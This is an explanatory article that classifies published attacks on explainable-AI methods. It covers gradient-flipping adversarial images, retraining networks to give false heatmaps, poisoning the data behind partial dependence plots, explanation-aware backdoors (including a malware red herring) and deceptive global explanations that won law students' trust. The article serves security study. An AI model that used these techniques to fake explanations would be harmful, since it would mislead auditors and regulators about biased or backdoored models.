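# How attacks on explainable AI are classified: objective, attack point and access level

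## What an explanation is and what it means to attack one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into methods for showing people why a machine-learning model made a given prediction. Developers use these methods to find faults in a model, auditors use them to check whether it treats people fairly, and security analysts use them to spot inputs that someone has tampered with. These uses depend on the explanation being true to the model, and researchers have published many ways to make explanations misrepresent it. An attacker can make the explanation misleading while the prediction stays correct, or keep the explanation looking normal while the prediction goes wrong. Attacks differ in what they achieve, which part of the system the attacker changes, and how much the attacker has to know. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several classifications of these attacks, and the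 same attack can fall into different categories under different schemes.

### Models and explanations

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of d numbers called features, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The features are pixel values in an image, and might be income and age in a loan application. The function also depends on its parameters θ, which in a neural network are mainly the weights. Training fits these parameters to a dataset of labelled examples. We write f_θ when the parameters matter.

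A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction that a separate method computes after training. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write it as g(f, x), where g is the explanation method, f is the model and x is the input. An attacker can change the explanation by changing the input, changing the model or replacing the explanation method.

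Explanations can reveal flaws in a model, which gives some people a reason to attack them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right. Explanations of single predictions gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, so someone who wanted to get such a classifier past a review would have to alter or hide the explanations.

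### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

Most of the attacks concern feature attribution, a kind of explanation that scores each input feature by its influence on the prediction. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture.

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input, g(f, x) = ∇ₓf(x). Entry i is how fast the output changes when feature i alone changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the gradient to draw saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that matter for a given class. For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere and describes the model completely. But *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) compares the output of deep networks to rough terrain with steep edges and valleys, where the slope at one point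 is a poor guide to the slope nearby.

Perturbation methods leave derivatives aside and watch what happens to the output when parts of the input go missing. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, does this for an image in four steps:

1. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. It produces many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
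3. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of the class under explanation.
4. It fits a simple linear model to these results, with more weight on copies that are close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

LIME looks for the surrogate model s that minimises L(f, s, πₓ) + Ω(s), where L measures how badly s imitates f near x, πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity to keep s readable. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if f is strongly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. Noppel adds that the explanation relies on the model's outputs for images with grey holes, which are unreliable because such images look like nothing in the training data.

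SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the model's output as the payout. Reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected output moves when feature i arrives, and average over all orders of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

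The sum runs over every set S of features without i, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The scores and the base value (the expected output when no feature is known) add up to f(x), a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form that satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number of terms in an exact computation doubles with each added feature, so their Kernel SHAP estimates the values using LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights.

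Gradients are a white-box explanation method because computing them requires access to the model's internals. LIME and Kernel SHAP are black-box methods because they need only the model's outputs on chosen inputs. Security researchers use the same terms to describe whether an attacker, rather than an explanation method, can see inside the model.

### An explanation that flips while the prediction stands

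Suppose a model with two features computes f(x1, x2) = max(3·x1, 3·x2) and answers "yes" whenever f exceeds 1. At the input (0.51, 0.50), the first term is larger, so the output is 1.53. The gradient is (3, 0) because a tiny change in x2 has no effect. Moving each feature by 0.01, to (0.50, 0.51), leaves the output at 1.53 and the answer at "yes", but changes the gradient to (0, 3). A reader who took these gradients at face value as explanations would think that the decision rested entirely on x1 at the first input and entirely on x2 at the second.

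The prediction was never close to changing. To get a "no" from (0.51, 0.50), an attacker would have to lower both features to one third or below, reducing x1 by about 0.18 and x2 by about 0.17. A change little more than a twentieth of that size is enough to flip the explanation. A model can therefore be very robust to attacks on its predictions and still give explanations that are easy to overturn.

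Each gradient still describes f accurately at its own point, though. The mistake is to read a local slope as the reason for the decision, when at both points either feature alone would have been enough for a "yes". Whether this is a weakness of the method or of the model is partly a matter of taste. Baniecki and Biecek attribute it to the model when they discuss what they consider the first published attack on explanation methods, by Ghorbani and colleagues. They say the explanations are vulnerable because the neural network itself is vulnerable.

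SHAP behaves differently on the same pair of inputs. Suppose, for simplicity, that an absent feature counts as zero. At (0.51, 0.50), x1 contributes 1.53 if it is added first and 0.03 if it is added after x2, an average of 0.78. For x2, the two contributions are 1.50 and 0, an average of 0.75. At (0.50, 0.51), the two scores are swapped. Each score has moved by only 0.03, so a heatmap would look the same, yet the top-ranked feature has changed. An attack that caused this change would have barely worked if success is measured by the distance between the two explanations, but would have fully succeeded if the goal was to change the most important feature. Any claim that an attack "changes the explanation" therefore depends on how change is measured.

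The explanations so far are local, meaning that each concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. One simple way to produce one is to add up the absolute attributions over all inputs. For the two inputs above, the summed gradients give each feature a score of 3, which no longer shows the flip. The total also depends on which inputs are included. Whoever selects the data can make x2 look almost irrelevant without changing the model, by choosing inputs in which x1 is nearly always the larger feature.

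### Four basic attacks

Attacks on explanations reuse four techniques that already existed for attacks on predictions.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The attacker alters it at evasion time, when the finished model is in use. An adversarial example aimed at the explanation keeps the predicted class the same but changes the explanation, for example from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51).

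In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the victim's training procedure produces parameters that suit the attacker. A variant tampers with the dataset used to compute a global explanation and leaves the training data unchanged.

A backdoor is a behaviour built into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to notice the backdoor.

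In model manipulation, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly, for instance by training it further with an objective that includes the explanation. The altered model usually has to stay about as accurate as the original, or it would fail the checks before deployment.

Even under that last constraint, an attacker can change an explanation a lot by adding a small term to the max function. Suppose the attacker replaces f with f(x1, x2) + 0.01·sin(1000·x2). No output moves by more than 0.01, so the answer can change only for inputs whose output was already within 0.01 of the threshold. But the added term's slope reaches 10, and at the unchanged input (0.51, 0.50) the gradient goes from (3, 0) to roughly (3, −8.8). The SHAP values, computed as before, shift by less than 0.01, which shows that an attack on one explanation method need not carry over to another.

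The four names overlap too much to serve as a classification. "Poisoning" describes where the attacker intervenes and "backdoor" describes how the resulting model behaves, so one attack can be both. Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but they can also do it by manipulating the parameters.

### Three questions and three tests

One way out is to ask separate questions about each attack.

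The objective is what the attacker wants to happen to the prediction and to the explanation. A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation but not the prediction, as with the max function. An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction but not the explanation, typically to keep a wrong prediction from arousing suspicion. A dual attack changes both. Researchers call an attack explanation-aware if its objective includes altering the explanation or keeping it unchanged. This excludes attacks that leave truthful explanations unaltered and exploit them to obtain something else. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks, covers 25 studies of that sort, in which explanations help an attacker copy a model, find out whose records were in its training data, or reconstruct private inputs.

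The attack point is the part of the system that the attacker changes. The compact formalisation in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) has two attack points, the input x and the model θ. Noppel also counts the dataset and the system as a whole. The system as a whole is the attack point when an operator runs a biased model but reports explanations computed from a second, unbiased one. This is a form of fairwashing, which means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair, and it requires no change to the biased model's inputs or parameters.

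The access level is what the attacker knows or can query, as distinct from what the attacker can change. Someone who has the formula of the max function can see that the gradient jumps where x1 equals x2. Without the formula, an attacker can still estimate the gradient from the outputs at a few neighbouring inputs, but this takes extra queries. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents an attack on image classifiers that uses only the predictions and explanations a system returns, without access to the weights. In tests on two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and ViT-B16, it altered the explanations in a single step while the predicted class stayed the same. The explanation methods attacked included saliency maps, which shows that a white-box explanation method can be vulnerable to a black-box attack.

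*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) lists six criteria for a good set of categories. Three are that the categories should cover every case, should not overlap, and should lead to the same result regardless of who does the classifying. Howard and Longstaff found that plain lists of attack names overlap, because a virus may contain a logic bomb. Backdoors planted by poisoning cause the same problem today. These three criteria can also test a classification of attacks on explanations.

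Failing these tests makes a taxonomy less useful in practice. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted each security flaw to have one place, as each species has in biology, partly so that people could count the known flaws in each class and direct effort accordingly. Using two flaws as examples, they showed that each of the three schemes they examined allowed more than one classification. Passing the tests doesn't make a taxonomy useful either, since a scheme with a single category called "attack" would pass all three. Howard and Longstaff therefore also asked that a taxonomy give insight into its field. They expected even a satisfactory one to fall short somewhere, particularly where the information about the attacks is imprecise.

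## Five published attacks used as test cases

These five attacks test the classification on real cases. They first circulated as preprints between 2017 and 2022, and each interferes with something different: a single image, the weights of a network, the table of data behind a plot, a network with a hidden trigger, or the explanation itself. They were tested on image classifiers and tabular models of that period, so the percentages don't apply to current systems, though the designs are less dated.

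### Images altered by a few grey levels

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, set out to find pairs of images that look the same to a person, get the same label from a network, and get very different explanations. For an image x and a network whose weights stay fixed, they searched for the change δ that

maximises D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted class.

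Here I(x) is the explanation and D measures how far two explanations differ. The condition on δ means no pixel value may change by more than ε. The illustrations use ε = 8, and pixel values in ordinary digital images run from 0 to 255.

They took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They repeated the tests with a network of their own on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures 32 pixels square. They generated the explanations with the simple gradient and two refinements of it. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image to the input, and DeepLIFT passes the score back through the network by comparison with a reference. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, although the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

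Even the baseline, random noise, greatly changed which pixels scored highest. When every pixel was moved up or down by 8 at random, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. The purpose-built changes were far more effective. But Ghorbani and colleagues observed that random noise left the overall shape of the heatmap much as it was, so a low overlap is weak evidence that a person would see a different explanation. The distance the heatmap's centre of mass moved matched the visible change better. Integrated gradients was the most robust method on every measure they used.

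They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. The test set was 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers. At ε = 8, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average. For one sunflower picture, the explanatory images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the network classified the picture as a sunflower with higher confidence than before.

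To explain why such small changes suffice, Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a simple model, S = g(wᵀx), which passes a weighted sum of the features through a curve g. A change δ alters the gradient for every feature by the same proportion, wᵀδ · g″/g′. Within the limit ε, wᵀδ can reach ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has a fixed length, this sum can grow as fast as the square root of the number of features. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ε can have up to seven times the effect. The CIFAR-10 explanations were indeed harder to disturb.

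The simple model explains the size of the effect better than it explains how the heatmap changes. Since every score changes in the same proportion, the features keep their ranking, and a heatmap scaled to a fixed total, as theirs were, would look the same. Reordering the features requires a model with more bends, like the crease where the two terms of the max function meet. Extra layers also make it easier to preserve the label. In the one-layer model, the input change that most disturbs the explanation also most disturbs the prediction. In deeper networks the two directions can be perpendicular, so an attacker can change the explanation substantially while barely affecting the prediction.

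*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* describes later attacks that went further. Dombrowski and colleagues steered the explanation towards an image they chose without changing the prediction, and Zhang and colleagues changed the prediction while keeping the explanation close to the original. The eXIAA attack did not need access to the model's weights.

### Networks retrained to mislead

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) changed a network's weights instead of its input images. Altering an image misleads only the explanation for that image, but changing the weights produced false explanations even for images the attacker had never seen. They took three networks already trained on ImageNet (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and trained them further with an objective that rewarded both correct labels and false explanations.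 They tried to keep accuracy over the whole validation set unchanged, so individual predictions could still change as long as the newly correct and newly wrong ones roughly cancelled out.

Besides gradients, the explanation methods were Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back layer by layer to the pixels. Heo and colleagues distinguished "passive fooling", which makes the explanation uninformative, from "active fooling", which makes it false. In passive fooling, the explanation might highlight the frame of every picture or ignore the pixels that used to matter most. For active fooling, they swapped the explanations for two classes, African elephant and fire engine, so that in a picture containing both, the heatmap for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine.

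The researchers counted an explanation as fooled when it passed a numerical threshold, which they chose by experiment. They measured passive fooling on 10,000 validation images and active fooling on 200 composite pictures. In the table, accuracy means the share of images for which the network's top-scoring class is correct. The frame attack targeted Grad-CAM. The swap attack targeted LRP and was scored on the elephant explanations.

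| Network | Original accuracy | Frame attack: fooled | Accuracy after | Swap attack: fooled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 89.2% | 71.5% | 94.5% | 71.3% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 97.3% | 74.2% | 34.0% | 74.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 81.8% | 73.7% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

Accuracy fell by about two points in most cases. The largest drop was 3.1 points, for ResNet50 under a frame attack targeting LRP. The swap failed almost entirely on DenseNet121, whichever explanation method it targeted. Heo and colleagues attribute this partly to a strict threshold, since some of the heatmaps had visibly moved.

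The new heatmaps would be true if retraining had changed how the network decides. To test this on DenseNet121, they disturbed pixels in order of supposed importance and measured how the score fell. The order from the original heatmaps lowered the score almost equally well on the original and retrained networks, while the order from the new heatmaps did worse than a random one. So the retrained network still relied on the old areas, and the new explanations were false. This is good evidence, but it covers only one network and one version of the attack.

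Some of the attacks also worked on explanation methods they had not targeted. On VGG19, the swap aimed at LRP also fooled Grad-CAM in 96.5% of cases, but the swap aimed at Grad-CAM had almost no effect on LRP. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, was much harder to fool. The attackers could get a convincing false explanation from it only by giving up around ten points of top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the five highest-scoring.

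They had in mind an attacker who wants to deceive a regulator. Their opening example is a model that predicts income, whose explanations gave a lot of weight to race and sex. After retraining, the explanation gave the two features almost no weight, and accuracy was essentially the same. Dimanov and colleagues later pursued this use with models that make nearly the same predictions as an unfair original but whose explanations give sensitive features low scores.

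### Audit data altered, model untouched

*Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) describes an attack in which the developer submits the real model together with a doctored dataset on which to explain it. Heo and colleagues thought that a regulator would need the original model or the training data to notice their attack. In this case the auditor already has the original model, so it doesn't help to expose the attack.

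The target is the partial dependence plot, a common global explanation for tabular data. It shows the average prediction as one feature c takes different values z:

PD(z) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with feature c set to z)

The plot averages the model's predictions over the N rows of a dataset, so it depends on the other columns as well as on the model. With the earlier function, f(x1, x2) = max(3·x1, 3·x2), if x2 is 0.9 in every row, raising x1 from 0.2 to 0.8 leaves the average at 2.7, and the plot for x1 is flat. If x2 is instead 0.1 in every row, the same model's average rises from 0.6 to 2.4. The recorded values of x1 do not affect the plot because the method overwrites them, and Baniecki and colleagues did not change the column they were plotting.

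They used a synthetic regression problem and a public heart disease dataset with thirteen variables, altering only continuous ones. The models ranged from linear models and decision trees to support vector machines and neural networks. One of their two search methods required derivatives of the model's output. The other was a genetic algorithm, which needs only the outputs and so works on any model.

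The main demonstration uses a support vector machine that predicts heart attacks. Changing two other columns of the data could make the plot for age slope upwards or downwards. The disturbance to the data was measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Averaged over the variables, it was 0.027 for the rising plot and 0.021 for the falling one. Changing three columns could also make the model appear to ignore a patient's sex or to depend on it suspiciously, at distances of 0.026 and 0.023. The same technique can therefore hide unfairness in a model or make a fair model look unfair. However, these distances measure each column separately, so an auditor who examined how the columns vary together might find more disturbance.

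Complex models were generally easier to misrepresent, and random forests were fairly stable. The shape of a linear model's plot cannot change, because the other columns only shift the line up or down. Adding irrelevant variables often let the attacker change the plot more. On the heart data, with a network of three layers of 32 neurons, the largest change found rose from 41 to 227 (in scaled units) after eight columns of noise were added. But for a network with one layer of 128 neurons on the synthetic data, the figure fell from 54 to 39.

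Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario assumes the auditor cannot see the original data. They also used only small datasets, and left for future work the question of whether other explanations, including SHAP, have the same weakness.

### Backdoors in three variants

In 2023 Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, brought changes to the model and changes to the input together. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* is the preprint of this paper. As long as the trigger is absent, the network is supposed to give correct labels and its usual explanations. When the trigger appears, the outcome depends on the variant:

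- In the variant called "fooling explanations", the label stays correct and the explanation turns into a pattern chosen by the attacker.
- In a "red herring", the label changes to the attacker's chosen class and the explanation changes too, pointing the analyst at something harmless or meaningless.
- Under "full disguise", the label changes to the attacker's chosen class and the explanation remains what the original network would have given for the clean image.

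An earlier design worked the other way round. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Viering and colleagues altered a network so that its Grad-CAM explanations were false by default and a trigger restored the original ones.

Noppel and colleagues tested all three variants on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet20 with 91.9% accuracy and three explanation methods: gradients, Grad-CAM and a relevance-propagation method. Accuracy on clean images stayed between about 91% and 92% throughout.

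The first variant preserved the label less reliably than its description suggests. When the network had a single trigger, accuracy on images that carried it was 89.3% at best and 81.6% at worst, in an attack on gradient explanations. The red herring attack sent at least 99.4% of triggered images to the chosen class, and full disguise sent at least 99.8%. The red herring's false explanations included a plain square, a fixed random pattern and an inverted version of the original heatmap.

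It is harder to say how well full disguise preserved the explanation. Noppel and colleagues rejected the success thresholds of Heo and colleagues as subjective and reported distances instead. The mean squared error between the disguised and the original heatmap was 0.115 for Grad-CAM and 0.613 for gradients. The gradient heatmaps had already moved by 0.381 on clean images, though the researchers still found them very similar to the originals by eye. Gradient maps consist of scattered points, so a pixel-by-pixel distance can overstate how different they look. Even so, describing an explanation as "unchanged" is a looser claim for gradients than for Grad-CAM.

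Which variant is useful depends on the application. Full disguise suits images but would be pointless for malware, because an analyst would be suspicious of a program labelled harmless whose explanation lists malicious features. The researchers therefore chose a red herring for an Android malware detector. The preprint reports that, over ten runs, every malicious app with the trigger passed as harmless, and the top ten features in its explanation agreed 99.9% with the harmless ones the attackers had picked. On other apps, the detector's F1 score (a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms, 1 being perfect) fell only from 0.679 to 0.672. Neither score is impressive, and the apps dated from 2014 to 2016.

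Defences that rely on explanations to reveal an attack can fail against such backdoors.

In the preprint's experiments, a network altered to fool one explanation method usually did not fool the others, although Heo and colleagues had seen such transfer. An analyst who compares several methods may therefore notice a disagreement, unless the attacker has prepared for all of them. These backdoors also changed the weights more than ordinary ones do, which might make them detectable. The experiments covered only explanation methods that use a model's internals, but Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, extended model manipulation to methods that use only its outputs. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a countermeasure that draws on batch normalisation, a step in which a network rescales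 its internal values. Noppel and colleagues also tried combining an adversarial example that changed the label with a backdoor that changed only the explanation, and composite attacks of 2025 developed this separation.

### Explanations that law students trusted

The results so far are all computed distances and rates. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) instead asked people whether they would trust a model. They varied only the explanation and left the model and data unchanged.

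Lakkaraju and Bastani use global explanations in the form of short sets of nested if-then rules that imitate a model B. The fidelity of an explanation E is 1 − L(E, B), where L is the average disagreement between the two, so at 98% fidelity the rules and the model give the same answer in 98% of cases. They proved that high fidelity does not guarantee an honest explanation. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the model answers "yes" when the second is at least zero. A rule that applies the same test to the first feature has perfect fidelity but names the wrong feature. Real features seldom match exactly, but a second theorem covers the case in which the permitted features predict the forbidden ones well enough.

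The study concerned bail, where US judges decide whether a defendant may go free before trial. The data covered about 32,000 defendants, each described by 37 features. Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, all with at least some familiarity with bail decisions, and asked them which features a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail time and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted. It predicted outcomes correctly 83.28% of the time.

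Forty-one of the 47 students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model itself, which was simple enough to read, or one of three explanations of it. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the participant saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
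| First explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations were about equally faithful, so fidelity cannot account for the differences in trust. Participants mostly gave race and gender as their reason. Omitting those two features was enough to gain the trust of a large majority, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

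The study had only 41 participants in four groups, or about ten per group, so one changed answer moves a percentage by roughly ten points. Two people could account for the gap between 70% and 88%, which leaves little support for the idea that mentioning the wanted features added to the effect. Lakkaraju and Bastani also calculated that the third explanation made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, but the baseline for that ratio was 9.1%, which fits a single person out of eleven. The contrast between the two low figures and the two high ones is much better supported. Still, the participants were students answering one question online, and a practising judge with a case to decide might look more carefully.

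The six students left over from the main experiment could explore the model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them said they would trust it. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that the deception depended partly on the attacker choosing which explanation people saw.

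## Vadillo, Santana and Lozano on what a human observer can notice

The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study trusted or distrusted the same bail model depending on which explanation they saw. Research on adversarial examples usually requires only that an altered input look normal to people. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021), Vadillo, Santana and Lozano argued that this requirement is too weak when a person also reads the model's output. They published a longer journal version, *Adversarial Attacks in Explainable Machine Learning*, in 2025, with a review of existing attacks and altered images to illustrate the categories.

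### From the input to the explanation

In an ordinary adversarial attack, the person sees only the input and still recognises its true class. Pesce and colleagues similarly meant their attack on explanations to go "undetected by the human eye", but someone who reads the new explanation might still find it odd.

When the person also sees the predicted class, Vadillo and colleagues compare three classes: the model's, f(x); the one the person would choose, h(x); and the true class, y_x. The model and the person can each be right or wrong. An ordinary attack starts from an input that both classify correctly and makes the model misclassify it, so a person who sees the output may notice. Whether the attack does harm then depends on what that person can do about it. For example, an altered traffic sign endangers a self-driving car only if the driver doesn't take over in time.

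Showing people the predicted class also makes a new attack possible. If a doctor misreads a scan that the model classifies correctly, an attacker can alter the scan so that the model's prediction matches the doctor's mistake. Vadillo and colleagues call this "human error confirmation". It falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial example because the person had the class wrong from the start. It can also be harder to carry out when there are three or more possible diagnoses, because the attacker has to know or guess which mistake the doctor will make. Any other wrong prediction would visibly differ from the doctor's diagnosis.

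The last step adds the explanation. A_f(x) is the explanation given with the model's prediction, and A_h(x) is the one the person would give. Vadillo and colleagues write A_f(x) ≈ A_h(x) when the two explanations agree, and A_f(x) ∼ y when the model's explanation gives reasons that fit class y. For example, a bank's model may rightly reject a loan because the applicant's salary is too low. "The applicant is too young" would also fit a rejection, but it isn't the reason a loan officer would give.

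They assume that the model's class and explanation were both right before the attack, and that the person's still are. The cases they consider useful to an attacker are these:

| Case | Predicted class | Explanation agrees with the person's own | Class that the explanation fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 | correct | no | left open |
| A.1.1 | correct | no | the true class |
| A.2 | wrong | no | left open |
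| A.2.1 | wrong | no | the predicted class |
| A.2.2 | wrong | no | neither the predicted nor the true class |
| A.3 | wrong | yes | the true class, and ideally the predicted one too |

A.1 corresponds to prediction-preserving attacks, such as Ghorbani and colleagues' altered photographs. In the loan example, which is A.1.1, an applicant who believes that age was the problem won't try to fix the salary. A.1.1 also includes false explanations that blame a rejection on race or gender to discredit a model, and innocent-looking ones that hide a real bias.

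In A.2 both the classification and the explanation are wrong. Vadillo and colleagues regard A.2.1 as the most direct extension of the adversarial example, because the explanation supports the wrong class. In A.2.2 the input, the predicted class and the explanation all disagree, so an attentive person is likely to notice, and the attacker can do little more than lower trust in the model. In A.3 the classification is wrong but the person agrees with the explanation. Reasons for the true class may contradict the false label, but the attacker can get around this with an ambiguous explanation that suits both classes.

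The definition of A.2.2 changed between the two versions. Vadillo and colleagues at first required only that the explanation not fit the predicted class, reasoning that an explanation that disagrees with the person's can't fit the true class either. But in their own case A.1.1, the explanation disagrees with the person's and still fits the true class. The journal version drops the inference and requires that the explanation fit neither the predicted class nor the true class. This leaves a small gap, because a wrong prediction can come with an explanation that fits the true class in a way the person wouldn't have chosen, such as an X-ray labelled "normal" with a heatmap over a real but minor sign of disease. Such an attack belongs to A.2 but to neither of its subcases. Vadillo and colleagues didn't aim for an exhaustive list, so the gap isn't an error, but it means the labels can't be used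 to sort every attack.

### Who is looking, and for what purpose

Which of these cases poses a realistic threat depends on the situation, and Vadillo and colleagues describe eight situations. The preprint has the same eight, but it numbers high expertise S6 and partial expertise S7, and the journal version swaps the two. The table uses the journal numbering.

| Scenario | Example | Attacks that could work |
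|---|---|---|
| S1: nobody can correct the output in time | self-driving cars, mass content filtering | any that changes the class |
| S2: developers debug or validate the model | any task | A.1.1, A.2, A.3 |
| S3: the model's decision outranks the expert's | risk of reoffending, credit risk | A.1.1, A.2, A.3 |
| S4: user with no expertise | banking, malware classification | any |
| S5: user with medium expertise | complex medical diagnosis, economic forecasts | A.1.1, A.2.1, A.3 |
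| S6: user with partial expertise | image recognition with many similar classes | A.1.1, A.2.1, A.3 |
| S7: user with high expertise | ambiguous text or images | A.1.1, A.3 |
| S8: the explanation matters more than the class | predicting machine failures, loan decisions | A.1, A.2.1 |

Vadillo and colleagues say that these scenarios overlap. Some are defined by whether anyone can intervene, others by what the explanation is for or how much the user knows, so a developer who debugs a medical model is in S2 and also in one of the expertise scenarios.

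Whether an attack matters can depend on the purpose of the explanation. In S1 nobody reads the explanation before the decision takes effect, so changing only the explanation achieves nothing. For a maintenance engineer, however, a warning that a pump will fail is of limited use without the cause, and a correct warning with a false cause could send the engineer to the wrong part.

Expertise narrows the attacker's options. A user with medium expertise may be unable to diagnose a skin cancer but still know that dark spots matter, so the explanation has to highlight plausible spots. A user with partial expertise may recognise a reptile without being able to name the species, so the attacker can swap one reptile species for another but can't pass the reptile off as a bird. Highly expert users will, by definition, notice a wrong class or explanation. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano conclude in the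 preprint that ambiguity is the only way to deceive these users, but in the later version they say only that it can.

This definition of expertise is hard to reconcile with human error confirmation, which requires an expert who has already made a mistake. The two are consistent only if expertise is relative to the difficulty of the task. The same radiologist may be highly expert at reading a clear image and much less so with a borderline one. Vadillo and colleagues say that human errors are more likely in complex tasks such as diagnosis, or where the correct label is ambiguous, but their scenarios treat expertise mostly as a property of the user.

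The same application can also have different users. Vadillo and colleagues list malware classification under S4, among tasks whose decision criteria are secret or unknown to the user. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, who ruled out full disguise for malware, had in mind an analyst who reads the explanation. Both views are reasonable, since an ordinary phone owner would probably accept a harmless label that the analyst would reject.

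### One chest X-ray, several observers

The clearest illustration in the journal version is a chest X-ray of a patient with Covid-19. Vadillo and colleagues used a pretrained COVID-Net network, which sorts X-rays into "normal", "Covid-19" and other pneumonia with 92.6% accuracy. It labelled the original image correctly, and Grad-CAM produced the heatmap. They then looked for altered images x′ for which

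f(x′) = y_t, A_f(x′) = m_t and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε,

where y_t is a class and m_t a heatmap of the attacker's choice, and ε limits the change to the image. The search minimised a weighted sum of two errors, (1 − λ)·L_pred + λ·L_expl, one for the class and one for the explanation. Setting λ to zero gives an ordinary attack that leaves the explanation to chance.

The ordinary attack produced the label "normal", but the heatmap shifted to the centre and right edge of the picture, mostly over irrelevant areas. Vadillo and colleagues note that this does not always have to happen. The example still shows why an attacker who expects someone to read the heatmap would want to control it.

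One of the controlled attacks (A.2.1) combined the label "normal" with a heatmap spread fairly evenly over both lungs. A hospital employee who knows where the lungs are but can't read X-rays would probably conclude that the model had examined everything important and found nothing wrong. A radiologist who recognises Covid-19 in the image would reject the label, even if the heatmap looked sensible. The attack therefore succeeds against the employee but fails against the radiologist, although the pixels and the output are the same.

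The label also changes how people read a heatmap. Vadillo and colleagues note that the same even heatmap that was reassuring before would be unhelpful next to the label "Covid-19", because it would give no precise reason for the diagnosis.

When they moved the highlighting outside the lungs and kept the label "normal" (A.2.2), the attack became easier to spot, because the employee could see that something was wrong without being able to make a diagnosis. Only someone with no idea what a chest X-ray shows would be likely to accept the result.

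Another altered image kept the correct label, "Covid-19", and the right half of the original heatmap, but the left half was blanked out (A.1.1). This would not affect an automatic system that sorts patients by label alone, but a doctor who used the heatmap to judge how far the disease had spread might choose the wrong treatment. Even a radiologist would have less reason for suspicion than before, because the diagnosis is right.

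These differences between observers are predictions that nobody has tested on hospital staff. Vadillo and colleagues built the medical examples from a single image to illustrate the categories, and they report no success rates. They say that they have no expertise in chest X-rays. The dataset also has no reference heatmaps, so they assumed that the original heatmap was reasonable. Two doctors assessed the altered images and validated the claims about them, which is some reassurance, but this was not a user study. Lakkaraju and Bastani did measure whether people were deceived, in a small experiment.

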